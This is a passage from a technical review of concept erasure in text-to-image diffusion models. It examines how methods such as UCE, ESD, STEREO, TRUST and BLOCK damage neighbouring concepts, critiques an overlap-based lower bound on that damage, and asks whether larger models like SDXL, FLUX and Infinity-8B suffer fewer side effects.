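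The CLIP score also has a narrow range in practice. After erasure with EraseDiff, the model could draw a single requested object only 5.6% of the time, but its CLIP score on ordinary prompts was still 57% of the original model's. If near-total failure lowers the score by less than half, an edit that makes neighbouring concepts somewhat worse will barely change it.

### Does the damage show that concepts share weights?

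EraseBench and SEE both found more damage to concepts close to the target than to distant ones. We would expect this if the denoiser stored similar concepts in the same weights, but other mechanisms could produce the same result.

#### Confusion in the text encoder

By the cosine rule, an edit aimed at "cup" will also affect "wine glass" if the encoder gives the two terms similar vectors, even if the denoiser draws the objects with completely separate weights. Saha and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between CLIP text vectors, so their graph of damage against similarity is nearly a direct test of the rule. The graph can't show whether the overlap is in the encoder or the denoiser.

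EraseBench allows a rough comparison between two kinds of concept pairs. Some, such as lock and key, sun and moon, or needle and thread, are closely linked in language but look quite different. If the damage came mainly from shared visual features, these pairs should suffer less than lookalikes such as cats and tigers. Recognition fell by nearly the same number of percentage points in both groups with UCE, MACE and ESD, and fell more in the language-linked pairs with AdvUnlearn and Receler. Erasing "lock" reduced recognition of keys from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method.

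This suggests that associations between words matter. However, locks and keys also appear together in photographs, so the denoiser may have learned them together. A cleaner test would compare things that look alike but have distant text vectors with things that look different but have similar ones. None of these benchmarks makes this comparison or measures overlap inside the denoiser, as the overlap coefficient does.

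#### An edit that is too broad

Heavy retraining can damage a model generally, and the concepts nearest the target may just be the first to fail. General damage would explain the loss of counting and colour after nudity is removed better than shared features would. It would also better explain the large drop in SEE for objects outside the target's superclass.

The choice of method also matters when the model, the target and the strength of erasure are nearly the same. UCE, EAP, SAFREE and ESD each removed nudity from 93% to 93.5% of the test prompts. UCE raised the average score on T2I-CompBench++ by 1%, while EAP, SAFREE and ESD lowered it by 7%, 8% and 10%. All four methods started with the same stored concepts, so the differences must come from the edits.

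General damage can't be the whole explanation, though. It would make buses worse by the same amount whether the editor had erased "car" or "fork", but SEE found that damage depends on a concept's distance from the target. Houses and balloons also stayed intact in EraseBench, which general damage alone wouldn't explain. A stricter control would erase a meaningless target, changing the weights by as much as erasing a real one does, and then test the real target's neighbours. None of the three benchmarks includes this control.

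#### Confusion in the classifier

A classifier might also mislabel a correctly drawn ibex as a goat. All three benchmarks score the original model on the same prompts, which cancels constant errors but not errors that the edit makes more likely. If an edit makes an ibex look slightly less typical, CLIP's label may switch from "ibex" to "goat", and a small change in the image is then scored as a complete failure.

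In EraseBench, CLIP recognised "seal" in 53% of the original model's images, but in 67% to 74% after MACE, ESD or UCE was used to erase the concept. The edits more likely changed how CLIP divided the images between "seal" and close alternatives such as "harbor seal" than made the model better at drawing seals.

Other measurements make it unlikely that classifier errors explain most of the damage. Besides CLIP, Amara and colleagues used a system that generates questions about each prompt and answers them from the image. When they asked whether an object similar to the target was present, the share of yes answers fell from 89% to 83% with AdvUnlearn, 80% with UCE and 67% with MACE. The human comparisons also favoured the original model. In SEE, accuracy on preserved concepts after UCE was between 65% and 68% with all four classifiers.

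Classifiers can agree and still be wrong, since they could all be too lenient about attributes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 passed about 92% of SEE's prompts, many of which specify a size, a colour and a material, but on GenEval it gave a single object the right colour 71% of the time.

### One size of model

SEE is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests models other than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues repeated their tests with four methods on versions 1.5 and 2.1 and found nearly the same side effects. After UCE, accuracy on preserved concepts was 66.9% in version 1.4, 67.3% in 1.5 and 67.6% in 2.1. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder, but Podell and colleagues list its U-Net at 865 million parameters, against 860 million for version 1.4, so the tests compare denoisers of almost the same size.

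## Is some damage unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues, who ran the horse experiment, argue that no editing method can avoid side effects, although side effects differ greatly between methods. They offer a proof that thoroughly erasing a concept must disturb any concept that overlaps with it inside the denoiser, and they compare 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison is evidence of a trade-off between removing a target concept and preserving its neighbours, but the proof has gaps.

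### Measuring the overlap

The researchers record the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net at step 25 of 50. They average it over all positions in the image, so each prompt $p$ gives one vector, $\Phi(p)$. A concept's activation region $R_c$ is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images show the concept. They enlarge each region to $R_c^{(\rho)}$, which includes every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. The overlap coefficient of a target $u$ is then

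$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

This is the fraction of the target's enlarged region that other concepts also occupy. It is 0 if no other concept overlaps the region and 1 if other concepts cover all of it.

Computing these volumes is impractical, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. For "horse", they put the word into 50 prompt templates and do the same with ten candidate neighbours and three unrelated concepts. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its average vector is close enough to the average horse vector. They then take the median distance between two horse vectors and estimate $\kappa$ as the share of horse vectors that have at least one neighbour's vector within that distance.

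The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. With 50 samples, an estimate near 0.8 has a sampling error of about 0.06, so the order of cat, horse and bear could be due to chance.

Most of the overlap for "horse" comes from other words for horses. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse vectors, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If only the three animals that are not horses were counted, the estimate would be between 0.41 and 0.81.

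### From overlap to a minimum disturbance

The proof uses two assumptions. The first is that small changes in activations cause only small changes in what the model draws. If $g_u$ is the probability that an image shows the target, then for any two prompts $p$ and $p'$, and for the original or edited weights $\theta'$ and $\theta''$,

$$|g_u(\theta', p) - g_u(\theta'', p')| \le L\, \|\Phi_{\theta'}(p) - \Phi_{\theta''}(p')\|$$

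The constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the probability can change with distance. The second assumption is that a successful erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

After the edit, no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more thorough erasure. The edit must also move the vectors of non-target prompts by an average distance of less than $\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means better preservation.

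The argument has three steps:

1. A prompt in the target's region produces the target before the edit and does so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. The probability falls by at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so by the first assumption the vector must move by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$.
2. Other concepts occupy a fraction $\kappa$ of the target's region. Their prompts in the overlap move as well, so the average movement over all non-target prompts is at least $\kappa\Delta$.
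3. Combining the two steps gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above 0, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon = 0$) makes perfect preservation ($\gamma = 0$) impossible. The researchers estimate $L$ at 0.174 by varying prompts in the original model. With this estimate and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the minimum average movement is 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle.

In practice, erasing a concept also moves its neighbours. Erasing "horse" with TRUST moved the vectors for horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those for pony, donkey and deer by 8.8, and those for castle and car by 3.1. All six methods the researchers measured moved the related animals further than castle and car.

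However, the bound applies to activations, and a moved activation does not always mean a worse picture. Under the first assumption, moving a vector a distance $\gamma$ can change a concept's probability by at most $L\gamma$. This sets a maximum for the damage but no minimum, so the activation for a donkey prompt could move a long way and the model could still produce a donkey.

### Thirteen methods, five targets

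To test the trade-off, Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets separately. They generated 100 images from prompts naming the target, at least 100 from prompts that only hinted at it, and 50 for each neighbouring or unrelated concept. They then used CLIP to assign each image one of 65 labels. The table gives averages over the five targets.

| Method | What it changes | Target removed (UA) | Neighbours preserved (NP) |
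|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | weights, by training | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| CPE | added gates, by training | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| SLD | the denoising process | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| RECE | weights, by formula | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | weights, by training | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| TRUST | selected weights, by training | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| SalUn | selected weights, by training | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| SAFREE | text vectors and denoising | 91.4 | 64.7 |
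| SEOT | text vectors | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | weights, by training | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| UCE | weights, by formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| EraseDiff | weights, by training | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| SAeUron | autoencoder features | 78.4 | 59.0 |

SAeUron's averages leave out castle because its autoencoder has no features for that concept. STEREO's scores on the individual targets average 98.5 rather than 99.8, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

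No method has both a UA above 90 and an NP above 80, though TRUST comes closest. UCE preserves neighbours best but leaves the target in about a fifth of the images. Twelve of the methods keep unrelated concepts above 85% of their original rate, so most of the damage is to neighbours. The exception is STEREO, which keeps them at 71%.

STEREO first learns two artificial words that make the model generate the target again, then trains the model to suppress everything these words span. In tests on nudity, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that STEREO strongly resisted attempts to recover the erased content but made other images considerably worse.

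*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUST, a method designed to change the model as little as possible. TRUST finds the cross-attention weights that most affect the CLIP score between the target's name and the image, and trains only those. It repeats the search after every step because the set of relevant weights changes during training. A penalty based on 1,000 ordinary photographs protects other content.

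After TRUST removed nudity, FID on everyday captions changed by only 0.016. In the 13-method comparison, concepts close to the one TRUST removed lost nearly a quarter of their original rate. The two tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other, but a test on everyday captions would probably have missed most of this loss.

### Does more overlap mean more damage?

If the bound describes real models, targets with a higher $\kappa$ should be harder to erase cleanly. The table shows NP for three of the methods.

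| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbours | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
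| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn both follow the order of $\kappa$ exactly. A random ordering of five targets would do so one time in 120. ESD does not, but it also erased some targets much more thoroughly than others. It removed 94.5% of bears and only 75% of dogs, which may be why so many dog breeds survived.

The share of each target's neighbours that are examples of the target could also explain STEREO's pattern. All five of the dog's neighbours are dogs, four of the bear's five are bears, four of the horse's seven are horses, and only one of the cat's five is a cat. Among the castle's neighbours, only a keep comes close to being a castle, since it is part of one. Ranking the targets by this share therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $\kappa$. As with the mares and foals, much of this loss is intended, and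 STEREO scores 1.8 on dog largely because the erasure worked.

The classifier also has separate labels for several dog breeds, so an edited model that generates a recognisable labrador for the prompt "dog" is counted as having erased dogs.

Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on five more targets: snake ($\kappa$ = 0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83). Snake, fish and tree have moderate $\kappa$ even though all their neighbours are kinds of the target, so they help distinguish the two explanations. STEREO's NP for the five targets was 25.1, 23.2, 26.6, 19.2 and 16.0, respectively. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between $\kappa$ and NP is −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EraseDiff and −0.15 for ESD, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. This suggests that $\kappa$ is somewhat predictive of the damage from STEREO, but much less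 so of the damage from ESD.

The effect is also small among the five added targets. Averaged over the four methods, NP falls from 65.0 for snake to 58.8 for car, while $\kappa$ more than doubles. The scores for fish, tree and butterfly differ by less than one point. Much of the trend therefore depends on a few targets at the extremes.

SAeUron's results show that factors other than $\kappa$ can matter a lot. It removed 78% of both dogs and horses, but NP was 4.3 for dog and 82.5 for horse. A difference of 0.08 in $\kappa$ can hardly explain that gap.

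The autoencoder is a more likely cause. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained it on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already fine-tuned for a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles. They tuned the edit strength and the threshold for choosing features separately for each object, and they warn that the results depend heavily on the autoencoder's quality. Wang and colleagues used the same autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and switched off one feature per target. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that SAeUron may spread a concept over several features. The scores would differ in this way if the "dog" feature responds to all dogs while the "horse" feature covers only part of the concept, but nobody has checked whether this is the case.

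Erasing a concept can also damage others that don't overlap much with it. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "English Springer", a dog breed, made the model worse at drawing all closely related concepts. But it got worse at drawing "Bell Cote" and "Oboe" whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others.

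### The clean exceptions

Wang and colleagues give results for individual targets for seven of the 13 methods. In those results, only three combinations exceed both thresholds:

| Target | Method | UA | NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | SEOT | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Castle | AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 83.1 |
| Snake | ESD | 97.9 | 81.3 |

Castle and snake have the two lowest values of $\kappa$, as the researchers would predict. SEOT's result on castle is convincing, since palaces and cathedrals are not castles. Its result on snake is unconvincing because snake's neighbours are anaconda, boa, cobra, garter snake, king snake, python and rattlesnake, so an NP of 81 means the edited model still draws many snakes.

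STEREO's NP of 32 on castle shows that a method can do far more damage than the overlap requires. This is consistent with a lower bound on damage, and it means that heavy damage from one method can't establish how much was unavoidable.

### How firm are $\kappa$ and $L$?

The estimate of $\kappa$ varies with the step and the layer. For castle, it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. For horse, it stays between 0.80 and 0.84. The proof works for any step at which its assumptions hold, so if $L$ were the same for both concepts, it would give them almost the same minimum disturbance at step 10. The estimate for castle also ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across layers at step 25.

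The value of $L$ is less certain still. The estimate of 0.174 comes from changing prompts in the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with an edited one. In a second calculation, the researchers assumed that STEREO sits exactly on the bound and solved for $L$:

$$L = \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{\text{average movement of neighbours}}$$

They obtained nearly the same value of $L$ for all five targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and took this as support for the theory. But they fitted $L$ to the bound instead of measuring it independently, so the similar values show only that neighbours moved roughly in proportion to $\kappa$. Most of that pattern comes from castle, whose neighbours moved by 76, while those of the four animals moved by 233 to 257.

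The calculation also combines $\kappa$ from the middle layer with movement from a later layer. In the later layer, castle has a slightly higher $\kappa$ than cat (0.39 against 0.36), though castle's neighbours moved only a third as far as cat's. If we use the later layer's $\kappa$ throughout, the fitted $L$ is no longer constant and ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

The fitted values are also about 50 times smaller than 0.174. The researchers suggest that probabilities respond differently to small and large movements. The two calculations also use different scales, because only the first averages activations over image positions.

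### A fraction of the wrong total

Step 2 of the proof depends on how often a random non-target prompt lands in the overlap. Wang and colleagues assume this probability is at least $\kappa$. But $\kappa$ is a fraction of the target's region, while the probability is a fraction of all prompts for other concepts.

Suppose a model can draw 64 concepts besides horse, seven of which are neighbours, and every prompt for those seven falls in the overlap. A random non-target prompt then falls there 7/64 of the time, or 11%, although $\kappa$ may be 0.81. With 1,000 other concepts and the same seven neighbours, the share is 0.7%. Adding distant concepts such as teapots and volcanoes leaves $\kappa$ unchanged but brings the average disturbance close to zero, so the bound fails when there are many of them.

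The researchers' own measurements show the same problem. When they used STEREO to erase "horse", related animals moved by 9.0 on average, and castle and car by 2.1. If seven of 64 concepts moved like the related animals and the rest like castle and car, the average across all 64 would be 2.9. The bound requires an average of at least 4.3 when $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon$, the share of hinting prompts that still produced a horse, is 0.075. A larger $L$ would remove the conflict, but the researchers have no separate measurement to support one.

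Averaging over neighbours alone would avoid the dilution, and NP already does this. But $\kappa$ would still be the wrong fraction. If a small target region lies entirely inside a neighbour's region that is five times as large, $\kappa$ is 1, yet only a fifth of the neighbour's region overlaps the target.

### Nearby is not the same as inside

Step 2 also assumes that a donkey prompt near the horse region must move as far as a horse prompt. The researchers justify this by continuity, meaning that an edit should move nearby vectors by similar amounts. A simple example shows why continuity is not enough.

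Suppose activations are points on a line, with every horse prompt at 0 and every donkey prompt at 1. The probability of drawing a horse falls steadily from 1 to 0 between them, so $L = 1$. An edit that moves all horse prompts to 1, where the model draws donkeys, and leaves donkey prompts in place removes every horse and satisfies both assumptions. But if $\rho = 1$, the enlarged regions run from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2, so $\kappa$ is 1/2. By the bound, donkey prompts should then move by at least 1/2 on average, yet they don't move at all. The same conflict arises if the movement decreases continuously from 1 at the horse prompts to 0 at the donkey prompts.

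The donkey prompts can stay still because they never produced horses. What the first assumption does prove is a weaker bound:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{L}\, \mathbb{E}_p\big[\max(0,\; g_u(\theta, p) - \varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the original weights and $\mathbb{E}_p$ the average over non-target prompts. The edit must change the model's output for every prompt that used to produce the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. This includes "mare" if the classifier counts mares as horses, but it includes "donkey" only to the extent that donkey prompts sometimes produce horses. Some disturbance is therefore unavoidable when two concepts share images, but closeness in activation space alone does not make it so.

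Some methods try to use this room. *SuMa* (2025) maps the target onto a nearby but distinct concept, much as the edit on the line does, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. *SuMa* claims to remove narrow concepts completely while preserving the model's usefulness, but it measures usefulness with FID and CLIP scores, which can miss damage to neighbouring concepts.

*Semantic Surgery* (2025) offers a guarantee in the opposite direction to the bound. The method alters a prompt's text vectors only when it detects the target in them, and otherwise the image stays exactly the same. A donkey prompt is therefore safe unless it triggers a false alarm. To erase horses thoroughly, the detector would still have to flag prompts that only hint at a horse without flagging similar prompts about donkeys.

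### What the bound implies about model size

The bound contains no parameter count. For a given $\varepsilon$, model size can affect the minimum disturbance only through $\kappa$ and $L$.

The role of $L$ is partly a matter of scale. If a larger model had activation vectors twice as long but drew the same images, all distances would double and $L$ would halve. The minimum $\gamma$ would double too, with no change in anything a user could see. Multiplying both sides of the bound by $L$ removes this effect:

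$$L\gamma \ge \kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)$$

The right side of the bound depends only on $\kappa$ and the strength of the erasure. If the bound held, a larger model would allow cleaner edits only when its concepts overlapped less.

More width might reduce $\kappa$ where concepts overlap because the model is too narrow to keep them apart. It would do little where concepts share features, and even less where the neighbours are examples of the target. Mares cover most of the horse region because they are horses, and there is no reason to expect a larger model to separate the two.

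The formal definition is also a poor tool for comparing widths, because the volume two regions share depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Suppose the enlarged regions of two concepts are balls of equal size whose centres are a fifth of a radius apart. They share at most 4% of their volume in 640 dimensions and 0.16% in 1,280. Doubling the width would therefore appear to remove nearly all the overlap, even though the balls' relative positions are the same.

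The sample estimate is less prone to this because it counts how many of the target's vectors have a neighbour's vector within a radius set by the target's own spread. It is therefore better for comparing models of different sizes, if researchers use comparable layers, denoising steps and neighbours.

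## Do larger text-to-image models suffer fewer side effects?

Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on SDXL and FLUX, whose image networks have about 3 and 14 times as many parameters as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ESD to erase "dog", "cat" and "castle" from each model, one at a time. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of images without the target (UA), followed by how well the model preserved the target's neighbours (NP).

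| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 75, 93.5 | 77, 77.1 | 78, 35.6 |
| Cat | 66, 87.4 | 99, 90.9 | 83, 37.8 |
| Castle | 88, 83.0 | 91, 85.0 | 85, 40.5 |

Side effects do not shrink steadily as the parameter count rises. SDXL preserved neighbours about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an average NP of 84 against 88, but FLUX averaged only 38. The damage in FLUX was mainly to neighbours. On three unrelated concepts, it kept at least 95% of its success rate, compared with 100% for SDXL and at least 96% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. According to the theory, extra width should help unrelated concepts most, but here they had almost no room to improve.

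"Dog" looks like the fairest comparison because the edits removed nearly the same share of dogs from all three models. Its NP falls with every step up in size, but this could mean that the edit worked better on the larger models, since all of its neighbours on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are themselves dogs. The results for prompts that only hinted at a dog fit this reading. The edit cut the share of these prompts that produced a dog from 26.5% to 8.5% on FLUX, but only from 27% to 17.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

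Castle is a better test, because palaces and cathedrals are not castles. The two-point difference between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is too small to matter with 50 images per neighbour. FLUX preserved less than half as much as either model, although the edit removed slightly fewer castles from its images.

SDXL's result for "cat" is the best sign that size helps. The edit removed far more cats from SDXL than from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet SDXL's NP was slightly higher. However, one of the five neighbours of "cat" is "kitten". If Wang and colleagues used the same five on SDXL, an NP of 90.9 means that the edited model still drew kittens at least half as often as before, unless it got better at drawing big cats. The edit may have weakened the model's response to the word "cat" more than its ability to draw cats.

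The overlap coefficient $\kappa$, the estimated share of a target's activation region that its neighbours also occupy, does not explain the differences between models. For castle, $\kappa$ rises from 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.72 in SDXL, yet NP stays the same. For cat, $\kappa$ falls from 0.77 to 0.65, and for dog it hardly changes. Wang and colleagues point out that within SDXL, targets with higher $\kappa$ have lower NP. With only three targets, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six, and under ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same targets show the reverse, with NP rising as $\kappa$ rises.

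FLUX has no layer that corresponds to the one Wang and colleagues measured in the other two models. They tried a substitute, but it gave almost complete overlap for every target, and even for airplane and teapot (0.99), so we don't know whether concepts overlap more in FLUX than in smaller models.

### Three versions of ESD

Wang and colleagues changed ESD's settings from model to model. They set $\eta$, which controls how far training pushes the model away from the target, to 5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1 on SDXL and 2 on FLUX. Compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the learning rate was four times as high on SDXL and a fifth as high on FLUX. Training took 200 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, and 500 on FLUX. Developers have to adjust such settings to each model, but the adjustments also affect neighbours. More carefully chosen settings might have raised NP on FLUX, and worse ones might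 have lowered it on SDXL.

The edits also changed different kinds of weights in SDXL and FLUX. On SDXL, Wang and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. FLUX uses joint attention. In 19 of its 57 blocks, text and image have separate key and value matrices, and the researchers trained only the image matrices, which process every patch of the image whatever the prompt. In the other 38 blocks, text and image share one set of matrices, which the edit also changed.

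The edit to FLUX resembles ESD-u, the version of ESD that trains layers outside cross-attention. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it damaged many other artists' styles. Much of each edit acts on the image whether or not the prompt names the target. A matrix that acts on image patches may produce similar outputs for a donkey patch and a horse patch, even if the two words have very different vectors. FLUX's low scores could therefore come from which weights were edited rather than from its 12 billion parameters. Running ESD-u on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same three targets would help test this.

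The version of FLUX may also matter. Wang and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell, which its developers distilled, meaning they trained it to produce in one to four steps what another model produces in many. With so few steps, the model has fewer chances to correct an early mistake, so a small change in its weights might affect the final image more. This is only a guess, and repeating the edit on FLUX.1-dev, which takes more steps, would begin to test it.

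Wang and colleagues warn that NP is not strictly comparable between these models, because the models produce different kinds of images. The classifier might, for example, recognise one model's palaces more easily than another's.

### Does a better text encoder keep concepts apart?

Larger models often have different text encoders as well as larger image networks. If a newer encoder gave "horse" and "donkey" less similar vectors, an edit to one would affect the other less, even if the image network were no larger.

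Wang and colleagues applied their $\kappa$ estimate to the encoders of SDXL and FLUX. In SDXL's CLIP text space, nine of ten concepts scored 1.00, the maximum, and the tenth, castle, scored 0. In T5, one of FLUX's two encoders, all five targets tested scored 0 at each of four layers. By this measure, concepts are entangled in CLIP but separate in T5. Yet FLUX lost far more neighbours than SDXL, so good separation in the encoder was not enough to make the edit clean. The separation may have had little effect because the edit left the text's own key and value matrices in the joint blocks unchanged.

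The zeros for T5 probably also exaggerate the separation. The estimate counts overlap only with candidates whose average vector lies within a threshold distance of the target's. No candidate qualified in T5, so $\kappa$ was automatically 0.

The closest candidates were sensible, such as "puppy" for "dog" and "palace" for "castle", but their distances were 1.6 to 3 times the threshold for counting as neighbours. That threshold depends on the pool, because it is the distance below which the closest quarter of all pairs fall. If the dog breeds lie very close to one another, they lower the threshold, and "puppy" can fail to qualify as a neighbour of "dog" without being far from it.

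The researchers also measured the same ten concepts inside SDXL's denoiser, where horse scored 0.72, car 0.68 and dog 0.60. The other seven scored 0, including pony, donkey and cat, which had all scored 1.00 in the text space. Taken at face value, these scores mean the denoiser separates most of the concepts that the text encoder entangles. This would support the idea that a larger denoiser helps, because its size can make up for similar text vectors only through its extra layers.

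But car scores 0.68 on this estimate while truck scores 0, which is odd because truck is the only other vehicle in the set and closeness should be mutual. The method can produce this asymmetry because it sets each concept's radius by how widely that concept's own vectors spread. Wang and colleagues also averaged the text vectors differently from the denoiser's activations, and they treat the comparison as descriptive.

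### One family at two sizes

Infinity-2B and Infinity-8B share a basic design and use Flan-T5 as their text encoder, so comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of size. They may still differ in other ways, such as their training data. Kumar and colleagues removed styles and objects from both models with UCE, LocoEdit, their own method BLOCK, and SafetyGap, which other researchers designed for autoregressive image models.

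BLOCK acts on the layer that converts the encoder's text vectors to the width of the image network. It replaces this layer with a transcoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the text vector of one token, and $\hat{y}$ approximates the original layer's output. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column for each feature. The output is the sum of the columns for the 32 kept features, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a fixed offset. Kumar and colleagues train the transcoder to match the original layer on 17,600 prompts, without running the image network.

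To remove "horse", the method finds the 32 features that the word activates and overwrites their columns so that the features together produce the output of an empty token. If "donkey" activates none of these features, its output stays the same. If it shares eight of them, those eight now contribute fragments of the empty token's output, while the other 24 features that "donkey" activates work as before. Side effects therefore depend on which transcoder features the two words share, and the image network's own weights never change.

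Kumar and colleagues' retention scores do not account for accuracy before the edit, so the table shows each score divided by the unedited model's accuracy. The unedited models' accuracy was 95.6% (Infinity-2B) and 96.4% (Infinity-8B) for objects, but only 38.8% and 63.2% for styles. In each cell, the first percentage is for Infinity-2B and the second is for Infinity-8B.

| Method | Other objects after removing an object | Styles after removing an object | Other styles after removing a style | Objects after removing a style |
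|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoEdit | 71, 73 | 89, 91 | 97, 94 | 65, 66 |
| UCE | 73, 72 | 81, 89 | 90, 93 | 78, 71 |
| SafetyGap | 82, 93 | 69, 83 | 64, 91 | 87, 94 |
| BLOCK | 88, 99 | 99, 97 | 102, 101 | 94, 99 |

Object removal gives the fairer comparison because each method's removal rates for the two models differed by at most four points. After these edits, the larger model preserved other objects no better than the smaller one under UCE, only slightly better under LocoEdit, and 11 points better under SafetyGap and BLOCK.

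The result for UCE fits the cosine rule, since both models start with the same text vectors. The accuracy on other objects shows no sign that the larger model's conversion layer spread those vectors further apart, or that its extra parameters absorbed some of the change.

These tests measure damage to mostly unrelated concepts. The benchmark's 20 object categories include bear, butterfly, sandwich, statue and waterfall, and few pairs are as close as horse and donkey. In theory, added width should reduce this kind of damage, so the flat results for UCE and LocoEdit are some evidence against the theory, while the large gains for SafetyGap and BLOCK support it. None of these results show whether a larger model protects closely related concepts.

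### Why BLOCK might do better on the larger model

BLOCK's gain of 11 points could come from the transcoder, a small added network, instead of the image network. Kumar and colleagues tested different ways of training the transcoder on Infinity-2B. When they trained it only to match the original layer, the classifier recognised objects in 60% of images after a style removal. When they added two training terms that bring more of the features into use, the figure rose to 90%, while the rate of style removal stayed nearly the same. This 30-point difference on a single model is much larger than the 5 points that separate Infinity-2B from Infinity-8B on the same measure. The transcoder also takes up more storage on the larger model (0.70 GB against 0.51 GB).

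The transcoder's training prompts covered the same objects and styles as the tests. In a separate experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder on only five of the ten styles. UA was 71% for those five and 53% for the five left out, and accuracy on other styles also dropped, from 70% to 51%. Some of BLOCK's cleanness therefore comes from training on the tested concepts, and it might do more damage to concepts outside the training prompts.

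A simpler possibility is that the larger image network is less sensitive to small errors in its text vectors. The transcoder never copies the original layer perfectly, so it slightly alters the vectors for every concept. A model that can still draw a recognisable bear from a slightly altered vector would score well even if its concepts were no more separate than a smaller model's.

### How much did the edits remove?

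UA has the same problem as the retention scores, because a model that rarely draws a style correctly seems to have forgotten it before any editing. Infinity-2B fails to show the requested style in 61.2% of its unedited images, so its UA starts at 61%, while Infinity-8B's starts at 37%. UCE's style-removal scores of 69% on Infinity-2B and 77% on Infinity-8B look similar but represent very different amounts of erasure. If the removed styles were about as recognisable as the average style, UCE reduced how often they appeared by only 19% on Infinity-2B and by 63% on Infinity-8B.

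SafetyGap's cut rose similarly, from 26% to 63%. LocoEdit's rose from 52% to 68% and BLOCK's from 66% to 77%. All four methods therefore removed styles more thoroughly from the larger model. UCE and SafetyGap also preserved a larger share of other styles there, as a cleaner edit would. But UCE did more damage to objects on the larger model, perhaps because its edit was stronger. The smaller model's style results are also hard to judge, since the classifier missed most of its styles even before the edits.

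The correction changes the results for FLUX even more. The classifier found the requested style in only 31.8% of FLUX's unedited images, so UA was already 68% before any edit. LocoEdit and UCE scored 66% and 67% after style removal, so they seem to have removed no styles from FLUX. Their high accuracy on FLUX's other styles is therefore not evidence of a clean edit.

Some measures of image quality also improved with size. Kumar and colleagues calculated FID between edited and unedited images, excluding the removed concept, so a lower value means the edit changed other images less. From Infinity-2B to Infinity-8B, FID fell from 92 to 56 with LocoEdit, from 78 to 62 with UCE and from 91 to 54 with BLOCK, which suggests that edits to the larger model had smaller side effects. However, on Infinity-2B, BLOCK had a worse FID than UCE even though it preserved far more objects and styles, so FID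 may reflect changes in an image's general look that leave its content intact. HPSv3, which predicts how people would rate an image for a given prompt, differed little between the two model sizes. UCE kept 89% of the unedited score on the smaller model and 92% on the larger, while LocoEdit kept 92% and 91%.

### Removing ten concepts in a row

Kumar and colleagues also removed up to ten concepts one after another and tracked a combined score:

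$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{UA} + \frac{\text{IRA} + \text{CRA}}{2}\right)$$

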